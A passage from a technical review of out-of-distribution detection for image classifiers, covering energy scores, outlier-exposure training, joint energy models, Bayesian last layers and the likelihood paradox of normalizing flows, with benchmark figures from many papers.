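Energy's consistency supports using it more strongly than its best results do. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compared scores on nine common datasets, some with images from other collections and some with held-out classes, and found that energy and the largest logit tended to do best on both kinds. Researchers also still use energy in new methods. *Catalyst* (2026), which rescales the score for each input, starts from energy because it is widely used, simple and effective.

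### Transformers and pretrained networks

More recent tests on transformers are much less favourable to energy. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors on four ImageNet networks, two convolutional (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The table shows the AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images. GEN measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread.

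| Network | Confidence | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.833 |
| RegNet | 0.871 | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.798 | 0.707 | 0.838 |
| Swin-T | 0.815 | 0.773 | 0.850 |

Energy detected unfamiliar images better than confidence did on both convolutional networks, but worse on both transformers. With each transformer, energy did worse on all five test sets, so the result isn't due to one unusual dataset. On the hardest test set, ViT-B/16 had an AUROC of 0.588 with energy and 0.689 with confidence.

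GEN did better than energy on all four networks, even though it uses only the class probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to every logit. If energy's main advantage were that it keeps the overall level of the logits, we would not expect GEN to do so well. At least some of the benefit probably comes from treating ambiguous photographs better, which doesn't require the overall level.

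Energy may have done poorly on the transformers because both apply layer normalisation shortly before the last layer. This largely fixes the length of the feature vector, so a much shorter vector can no longer signal an unfamiliar image. Confidence loses that signal too, but it can still fall when an unfamiliar image resembles several classes at once. Gursoy and Mansard did not test this explanation, and differences in the networks' training could matter as much.

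Some classes have higher logits than others on average. Correcting for this by subtracting each class's average before computing the energy barely changed the mean AUROC over the four networks, from 0.807 to 0.808.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that the best score depends on the network. They trained one convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned one pretrained vision transformer on each of four datasets. They judged scores mainly by how often the system accepts an input it gets wrong, averaged over thresholds, and used statistical tests to find which scores were indistinguishable from the best.

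On the convolutional network, energy and the largest logit were among the best scores for the unfamiliar datasets closest to the training data. For more distant datasets, scores based on distances to class boundaries or on similarity to typical class members did better. This is consistent with the OpenOOD results, because energy can beat confidence on distant datasets and still do worse than these other scores.

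On the transformer, the best scores measured either the size of a gradient or the error in reconstructing an input's features from the main directions of the training features. The gradient score, GradNorm, did consistently well. But in Gursoy and Mansard's tests, its AUROC on ViT-B/16 was only 0.405, worse than chance. Both sets of tests used vision transformers, but the training, datasets and measures of success differed.

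Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network learns matter more than how sophisticated the score is. They caution that they did not fully check whether the transformer's pretraining data overlapped with the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Such overlap is a problem for large pretrained models in general, since their pretraining may have included images of classes that are not on the classifier's list.

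### Why unfamiliar images often have high energy

A logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the logit for "dog" gives a weight of 1.5 to each of three features that respond to fur, a snout and floppy ears. A photograph of a dog activates them at 3, 3 and 2, which gives a logit of 12. A photograph of a kettle activates them at 0.5, 0 and 0, which gives 0.75. If the kettle doesn't activate the features of any other class either, all its logits are small and its energy is high.

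According to the familiarity hypothesis, such detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The kettle's handle and spout affect the calculation only if the network happens to have features for them.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* notes that its results fit earlier evidence that unfamiliar images have smaller feature vectors. Wei and colleagues measured shorter logit vectors for house numbers, and Kang and colleagues traced a weakening signal through the layers. Both findings also fit this hypothesis.

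The hypothesis also predicts several kinds of mistake. If a sofa hides most of a dog, the dog's familiar features weaken, and the detector may reject the image as unfamiliar. Blur can have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted or restyled images of known classes as familiar in a version of their ImageNet benchmarks, all current methods performed much worse.

If a photograph contains both a dog and a kettle, the detector responds to the dog's familiar features and misses the kettle. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) discusses a related failure, in which the anomaly consists of new features that the network represents poorly. An example might be an unfamiliar kind of crack in a familiar machine part. The paper reports that detectors miss fewer anomalies when they also check for parts of the input that the familiar features can't explain.

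New classes that closely resemble known ones are also hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confidently mistake such classes for familiar ones. Its tests arrange classes in a hierarchy, where a new class can be one or several steps away from a known class. In the example above, a wolf could activate the dog features almost as strongly as a dog does, in which case neither energy nor confidence would help much.

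Adversarial attacks can strengthen familiar features without adding anything a person would recognise. Gursoy and Mansard altered ImageNet photographs with ten kinds of attack designed to cause a wrong label but not to evade the detector. Energy distinguished altered photographs from unaltered ones with an average AUROC between 0.546 and 0.703, depending on the network. For one attack that changes the image in many small steps, the AUROC was 0.443 on ResNet-50, so the altered photographs looked more familiar than unaltered ones more than half the time. A single-step attack was easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.735.

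### Directions that the last layer ignores

An unfamiliar image can have clearly different features from a familiar one and still get the same energy, if the features differ only in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. Such a difference also can't be detected from confidence or any other score that uses only the logits.

Some feature differences change the logits only a little. *FEVER-OOD* uses the smallest singular value of the class-weight matrix to measure how weakly the last layer responds in its least sensitive direction. Among the directions that do affect the logits, a feature difference of length d changes the logit vector by at least d times this value. If this value is tiny, even a large feature difference may barely affect the energy.

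The paper proposes two remedies. One inserts a linear layer before the last layer to reduce the number of features. The other adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as the smallest singular value shrinks.

On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the combination reduced the average FPR95 from 0.393 to 0.365 and raised the AUROC from 0.918 to 0.927. Accuracy fell slightly, from 87.8% to 87.4%. These changes are relative to Dream-OOD, a method that already trains on artificial outlier images, rather than to an ordinary classifier. The improvement in FPR95 is larger than expected from the variation between the five training runs, but about three quarters of it comes from the texture images, one of the four test sets.

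The method may not work for the stated reason. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single linear layer. If 512 features pass through a layer of 100 and then produce 100 logits, at least 412 independent directions in the original feature space still have no effect on the logits. The extra layer moves this loss of information to an earlier step but doesn't remove it. Any gain must come from how the extra layer changes what the network learns.

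On CIFAR-10, detection also didn't consistently improve with fewer ignored directions. The starting network had 128 features and an FPR95 of 0.337. The best version had 96 features, with at least 86 ignored directions before the last layer, and an FPR95 of 0.282. Cutting the features to ten can remove all the ignored directions there, but the FPR95 rose to 0.376 and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.0%.

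The penalty may work partly through the common offset. When there are at least as many features as classes, the smallest singular value can't exceed

‖w₁ + … + w_K‖ / √K

where w_k is the weight vector for class k. Cross-entropy with weight decay pushes the sum of these vectors towards zero, as we saw earlier, so it also pushes the smallest singular value towards zero. A penalty that keeps the singular value up must keep the sum away from zero too. The average logit can then vary with the features, which affects the energy but not the confidence. In these experiments, however, the loss on artificial outliers could already produce such variation, so the penalty's own contribution is uncertain.

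The penalty's effects were also inconsistent. With Dream-OOD on CIFAR-100, the penalty alone reduced the FPR95 from 0.510 to 0.443, but on the ImageNet subset it raised the FPR95 from 0.393 to about 0.65. *FEVER-OOD* suggests that the penalty disturbed the features of a network whose last layer was already trained.

Small weights, like zero weights, can hide information. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that small weights help separate the known classes but suppress features that would help recognise unknown ones. Its detector therefore uses the features both before and after they are multiplied by the weights. In the paper's tests, each version contributed to detection.

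### Good benchmark scores and misleading landscapes

Energy can reach an AUROC above 0.9 on images, even though regions of low energy extend far beyond the data in the XOR example. Both can be true because AUROC depends on which unfamiliar inputs a test contains, not on how much of the input space has low energy.

For the first XOR network, the AUROC depends heavily on the choice of unfamiliar inputs, even though the network and its energy landscape stay the same. With the logits (z/2, −z/2), all four data points have an energy of −2.51. The midpoints between neighbouring data points, such as (1, 0), all have an energy of −0.69, so using them as the unfamiliar inputs gives an AUROC of 1. Using (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which both have an energy of −7.5, gives an AUROC of 0.

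*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter, no method can guarantee better performance than chance.

The choice of datasets in image benchmarks reflects such an assumption. The OpenOOD test sets contain digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, plants, animals and everyday objects. Almost all possible images are noise, but none of these datasets consists of noise. Nobody searched for images with especially low energy to include in them either. The familiarity hypothesis suggests why energy often works on these datasets, since a photograph of something new usually lacks many of the features the network learned to detect.

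That reasoning doesn't cover inputs that strengthen the features. A sensor reading with no upper limit can strengthen them by growing, and so can an attacker who searches for images with low energy. The benchmark scores therefore don't measure how many such inputs the detector would accept.

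## Training that confines low energy to the data

Cross-entropy on labelled photographs contains no term for inputs outside the training set, so a remedy has to add something that acts on them. An engineer can also train the model on outlier images or on images it generates, or change the network in a way that takes effect far from the data. Some remedies raise the energy of unfamiliar inputs, while others only lower the classifier's confidence in them.

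### Noise as outliers

Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with blurred noise and minimised

average of −log p(y|x) over training images + average of log(confidence) over noise images

The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, which with ten classes means a confidence of 0.1. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had an average confidence of 0.100 on new noise. But changing each pixel value by up to 0.3 raised the average to 0.985, so there were still inputs close to the noise that the network classified with high confidence.

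For each noise image, the second method uses 40 gradient steps to search for the image with the highest confidence among those that differ from the noise by at most 0.3 in every pixel. Training then lowers the network's confidence on the image it finds. The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on the worst case near noise |
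|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The worst-case method remained effective against a test attack of 200 steps, five times as many as in training. It also raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981, although the training data contained none. But neither method improved detection of the new classes in CIFAR-100, where the AUROC went from 0.856 to 0.852. Noise differs in texture from all photographs, so a network can learn to be uncertain about noise without learning what distinguishes a new animal from a known one.

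The classifier's test error was 8.4%, slightly lower than the 8.9% from ordinary training. The main drawback is computing time, because each noise image needs 40 additional forward and backward passes, about as many as in ordinary adversarial training.

These are still ReLU networks, so scaling up an input enough still makes them nearly certain. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. When the scaled images were clipped to valid pixel values, only 3.4% had a confidence above 95% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training. On SVHN, the share was still 50.2%.

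The loss on noise depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it doesn't determine the energy of noise. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so a uniform prediction can have any energy. If the logits must sum to zero, however, a uniform prediction means that every logit is zero, and the free energy is −log K, the highest value such a network can produce.

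### Photographs as outliers

Outlier exposure replaces the noise with a large collection of real photographs and again trains the network towards uniform predictions on them. The energy-bounded fine-tuning of Liu and colleagues uses the same kind of outliers but acts on the free energy directly. It adds to the cross-entropy a multiple of

average of max(0, F(x) − m_in)² over familiar images + average of max(0, m_out − F(x))² over outliers

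where m_in and m_out are the same two energy levels as before, and m_in is the lower one.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network for ten passes through the data. They took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over six test datasets, the average FPR95 of the energy score fell from 0.330 to 0.033, compared with 0.085 for outlier exposure. For a CIFAR-100 network, it fell from 0.736 to 0.476, compared with 0.581 for outlier exposure. Classification error stayed at about 5% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100.

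### Telling the data from the chosen outliers

These are large gains, but they depend on the choice of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the energy that minimizes this loss depends only on p(in|x), the probability that an input comes from the familiar set rather than the outlier set. This energy therefore ranks inputs in the same order as a two-class classifier that has learned to tell the familiar data from the outliers. Such a classifier can be very confident about inputs that resemble neither.

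Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and training outliers follow one centred on 2. Both have a variance of 1, and there are equal numbers of each. The log-odds of "familiar" are then 2 − 2x. At x = 0, the most common familiar value, the probability that the input is familiar, p(in|x), is 0.88. At x = −10 it is 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the best possible energy is lower at −10 than at 0, although either distribution would almost never produce such an input. This is the same mistake as in the example with classes A and B, but the classes are now "familiar" and "outlier".

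Outlier exposure has a slightly different optimum. With equal weight on both parts of the loss, the ideal network predicts

p(k|x) = p(in|x) p(k|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K

where p(k|x, in) is the correct class probability for a familiar input. Its confidence is therefore high only if the input looks familiar and clearly belongs to one class. This makes the score less dependent on the outlier set, but ambiguous familiar photographs get a lower score.

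Bitterwolf and colleagues used outliers from OpenImages, another large collection of photographs, to test the theory, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it over offensive content. The table gives the FPR95 of CIFAR-10 networks. The detector in the last row was trained without class labels, only to distinguish CIFAR-10 from OpenImages.

| Method | OpenImages test set | SVHN | CelebA (faces) | CIFAR-100 |
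|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.760 | 0.604 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.005 | 0.541 |
| Energy-bounded fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 | 0.002 | 0.656 |
| Data-against-outliers classifier | 0.000 | 0.062 | 0.087 | 0.838 |

When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, energy-bounded fine-tuning did worse than using an ordinary classifier's confidence, accepting 93% of the unfamiliar images compared with 81%. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy more than it had in Liu and colleagues' experiments, from 95.2% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100.

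A likely reason for the poor result is that the network partly learned to recognise which collection an image came from. Both CIFAR datasets are selections from 80 Million Tiny Images, so differences in resolution or processing that separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages would not help the network tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning also failed to improve detection of other images from 80 Million Tiny Images. But when Liu and colleagues took their outliers from that collection, their network's AUROC for CIFAR-100 images rose from 0.87 to 0.94.

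Training the classifier and the detector that separates data from outliers in one network improved the detector's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 somewhat, from 0.838 to 0.775. Combining the detector's output with the classifier's confidence reduced it to about 0.59. On average, this combination performed about as well as outlier exposure or an extra class for outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods in the same way and found that none was clearly best, so the choice of outliers probably matters more than the formula.

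Training on photographs doesn't cover inputs far from the data either. Rashid and colleagues multiplied random noise by 10,000 and gave it to CIFAR-10 networks fine-tuned by each method. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, networks of both kinds accepted all of the noise.

### Raising energy where the model samples

The training of a joint energy model needs no outlier collection, because the model produces its own. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier to maximise log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. For the second part, each training step uses the loss

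F(x) − F(x̂)

where x is a real image and x̂ is one that the model has generated. Minimising this lowers the energy of the real image and raises the energy of the generated one.

To generate x̂, the procedure usually starts from an image in a store of 10,000 earlier samples, but in 5% of cases it starts from random noise. It then moves the image toward lower energy for 20 Langevin steps. The joint predictive coding network is also meant to have low energy only near the data, but it relies on sharing hidden layers between its two kinds of prediction.

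The joint model classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of that loss arose because Grathwohl and colleagues had removed batch normalisation. That change alone raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%, so the joint training accounts for only about 0.7 of the 2.9 points. The group later trained such models successfully with batch normalisation.

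Computing time and instability were more serious problems. Each of the 20 steps takes about as much computing time as a step of ordinary training. The models also regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart them with lower learning rates or stronger regularisation. Because nobody can compute Z, the researchers also found it hard to verify that a model was learning p(x), except by looking at its samples.

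There is some evidence that the training changed the landscape as intended. Starting from noise, the researchers searched for images that each network would classify as a car with high confidence. The search still produced unstructured noise for an ordinary classifier, but it produced images with visible features of cars for the joint model.

Even so, the density p(x) was a mediocre detector. The table shows the AUROC of several models trained on CIFAR-10. The first four rows come from Grathwohl and colleagues, and the last two from Liu and colleagues. Glow is a normalising flow, a type of model that the last part of this section explains.

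| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Joint model, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Joint model, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Energy-bounded fine-tuning, energy | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The joint model's density did worse than an ordinary classifier's free energy on all three datasets, even though ordinary training doesn't tie that energy to p(x). Joint training raises energy only at the images the sampler produces, and because the sampler runs only 20 steps at a time, it may never reach some low-energy regions.

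Grathwohl and colleagues got better results by rejecting inputs where log p(x) is steep, because the density should change quickly around the atypical high-density inputs they had warned about. This gave the joint model an AUROC of 0.83 on SVHN, 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 on CelebA. Scoring inputs by the model's confidence worked at least as well on all three.

### Recent joint models

Training has remained difficult. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) still cites instability as the reason to look for other samplers. It considers a sampler developed for diffusion models, but its theory assumes noise that changes over time, whereas standard joint training keeps the noise fixed. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that later methods have improved stability and efficiency but either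 keep the sampling loop or replace it with a separate generator network. Nearly all the tests have used images.

The strongest recent results concern adversarial attacks. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the energies of CIFAR-10 photographs before and after an attack. The average difference was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier and 5.93 for the original joint model. Their method searches near each photograph for an altered version with high energy, then trains the network to reduce the energy difference between the two. This cut the average difference to 0.89, and the network classified 66% of attacked images correctly, compared with 7% for the original joint model.

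This method widens the low-energy region around each photograph to include slightly altered versions of it, whereas outlier training tries to shrink the low-energy region as a whole. Widening makes sense when the altered version still shows the same object. But a network that gives low energy to every slightly altered photograph of a dog could also give low energy to a photograph of a wolf.

### An added class that wins far away

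None of the training methods so far changes how a ReLU network extrapolates. Rashid and colleagues changed that by adding a class for unfamiliar inputs with an unusual logit. If h is the feature vector that enters the last layer, the logits are

z_k = w_k · h + b_k for the known classes

z_(K+1) = u · h² + c for the added class

where h² means the square of each feature and every weight in u is positive. Suppose the features grow in proportion to α along some ray, the largest known logit is 5α, and the added logit is 0.1α² − 10. Near the data, at α = 1, the known class is far ahead, with 5 against −9.9. The added class overtakes it at about α = 52, and by α = 100 it leads by 490.

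For any network with this added class, the probability of a known class can't approach 1 as the input moves away along a ray. Rashid and colleagues also prove that, for ReLU networks, the added class eventually has the highest probability along almost every ray. The proof assumes that at least one feature keeps growing. If every feature approaches a constant, the probabilities do too, and the added class's may not be the highest.

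The guarantee doesn't cover how the network behaves near the data. To handle inputs in that region, Rashid and colleagues trained the added class on 300,000 outlier photographs, so it shares the weaknesses of other outlier training there. On the noise multiplied by 10,000, the FPR95 was 0 for networks trained on each of five datasets. With an ordinary added class, whose logit is linear in the features, the FPR95 averaged 0.20 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the standard error is consistent with one run out of five failing completely.

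The squared features made little difference on more realistic test sets. CIFAR-10 networks with squared features had an average FPR95 of 0.060 across six of these sets, compared with 0.057 for the ordinary added class and 0.511 for a standard classifier. Fitting Gaussians to the features also rejected all the distant noise, but had an FPR95 of 0.380 on the realistic sets.

This remedy controls confidence rather than energy. Including the added logit in the free energy would make the energy fall with the square of the distance, faster than before. A detector should therefore use the probability of the added class.

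### Averaging over the weights

A Bayesian treatment replaces the single trained value of each weight with a range of plausible values and averages the resulting predictions. Far from the data, small differences between plausible weights lead to large differences between logits, so the average becomes less certain. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) analysed this for two classes and weights that follow a Gaussian. If the logit gap at some input has mean m and variance v, the averaged probability is approximately

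1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

Along a ray, m grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to distance squared, so m/√v approaches a constant and the confidence levels off below 1.

In the earlier network with one hidden unit, the gap was 0.5x for positive x, and the confidence was 0.99995 at x = 20. If the slope of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5, the confidence is 0.62 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = 20, and it barely rises after that. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the confidence levels off at about 0.9999999. The guarantee keeps the limit below 1, but it doesn't ensure that the confidence is low.

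Kristiadi and colleagues prove that it is enough to treat only the last layer this way, as Hoffmann and Klein did with brain scans. They estimate the Gaussian from the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights, so the network doesn't need retraining. With two classes, this approximation doesn't change the predicted labels.

The last-layer version also adds little computing time. Fitting it to a CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 without it. Versions that treat every layer needed between 100 and 151 seconds for the same predictions. The researchers chose a width for the Gaussian that kept confidence high on familiar images and low on random noise, so even this method relied on chosen outliers.

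For a two-class network trained on CIFAR-10 images, the method lowered average confidence on noise multiplied by 100 from 0.989 to 0.506, but it also lowered confidence on familiar test images from 0.963 to 0.764. The proof doesn't extend to more than two classes, though the method often worked in those cases too. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the AUROC rose from 0.109 to 1.000. On MNIST, the last-layer version failed, with a confidence of 0.999 on the noise and an AUROC of 0.096, while one of the versions that treat all layers reached an AUROC of 0.973.

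For unfamiliar images with normal pixel values, the gains were small. The AUROC of the CIFAR-10 network on SVHN rose from 0.958 to 0.964. We would expect this if the main obstacle for these images is missing features, because averaging over the last layer can't restore information that earlier layers have discarded.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, strengthened the guarantee. They add a random function, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features, whose variance is almost zero near the data and grows with the cube of the distance farther out. The ratio m/√v then shrinks to zero, and the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. In the one-unit example with a standard deviation of 0.05, adding a variance of 0.01x³ lowers the confidence at x = 20 from 0.9998 to 0.85, and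 at x = 1,000 the confidence is 0.56. The proof uses the same kind of approximation as before but covers any number of classes.

### When unfamiliar images have a higher likelihood

A model that learned p(x) well might seem to make all these measures unnecessary. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with several kinds of generative model, mainly with normalising flows such as Glow. A flow transforms an image x step by step into a noise vector f(x) of the same size, in a way that it can exactly reverse. Its log-likelihood is

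log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how ordinary the noise vector is. The second corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space around x.

After training on CIFAR-10, Glow needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for house numbers from SVHN. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values of an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, or a likelihood ratio of about 10⁹⁹⁰ in favour of the unfamiliar images. The same reversal occurred with two other kinds of generative model, and with handwritten digits after training on Fashion-MNIST. It did not occur when a model was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

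Grathwohl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.05 for Glow on SVHN. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.95 but would give only 0.45 on CIFAR-100 and 0.43 on CelebA, so nobody could know in advance when to reverse it.

### Why the likelihood reverses

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute part of the effect to differences in variance. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a familiar image follows an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that unfamiliar images have the same mean but a variance of 0.25. Even under the true p(x), the energy of the unfamiliar images is 1,152 lower on average, because they lie closer to the centre. The 2025 review *Machine Learning* adds that directions in which familiar data vary little can dominate the likelihood.

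In this example the model is perfect and only the way we use it is wrong. That can't be the whole explanation for real photographs. A collection of animal and vehicle photographs almost never contains anything like a house number, so the true density of house numbers should be tiny, and Glow's estimate must be badly wrong.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows mostly learn relationships between neighbouring pixels and general transformations that aren't specific to the training images. A smooth image of a house number fits these patterns very well. Detection improved when they changed the architecture to favour the content of the images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly reports that the reversal is strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. It also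 reports that partly trained flows usually detected unfamiliar images at least as well as fully trained ones, though Nalisnick and colleagues had seen the reversal throughout training.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give a reason to expect disappointing results even without such errors. Ranking inputs by p(x) gives the same order as ranking them with a perfect classifier that distinguishes the data from uniform noise. Training a generative model is therefore a form of outlier training with noise as the outliers, and Hein and colleagues found that training on noise did not help detect the new classes of CIFAR-100.

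A better fit can also make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to a classifier's features, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariances towards a round shape. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. In their one-dimensional example with two Gaussians, moving the model's centre away from the unfamiliar inputs has the same effect.

### Ways to use a generative model better

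One response is to reject inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. A typicality test does this by measuring how far an input's log-likelihood is from the average for familiar data. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.25, it would separate the two groups almost perfectly. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied the test to single images with a diffusion model and reported significant gains on SVHN and on artificial images. But the test can't help when familiar and unfamiliar images have the same range of likelihoods, and Grathwohl and colleagues cite earlier work where this happened.

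Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, examine the noise vector instead. An image's noise vector can have an ordinary likelihood and still contain patterns that random noise would almost never have. For example, a vector of 3,072 values that are all exactly 1 has the same Euclidean length as a typical Gaussian sample but clearly isn't one. They found that unfamiliar images produce highly atypical noise. They detect it with a statistical test that needs no outliers and strictly limits the rate of false alarms.

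Another approach is to change the inputs to the flow. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, disturbs each image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar ones. This corrected the ranking even when the flow received meaningless noise instead of the image, so in that case the information about familiarity must have come from the comparison with the stored images.

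Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) defend likelihood most directly, in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They attribute its failures at detecting unfamiliar inputs to the properties of raw pixels, so they use a diffusion model to estimate the likelihood of features from a pretrained network instead. Their detector performed about as well as the best existing methods. It still depends on the pretrained features, since two images with the same features get the same likelihood.

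The reversal may also be mainly a problem with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why it is rare in tabular data. Part of the reason could be that columns such as age and blood pressure lack the strong similarity that makes neighbouring pixels in smooth images easy to predict.
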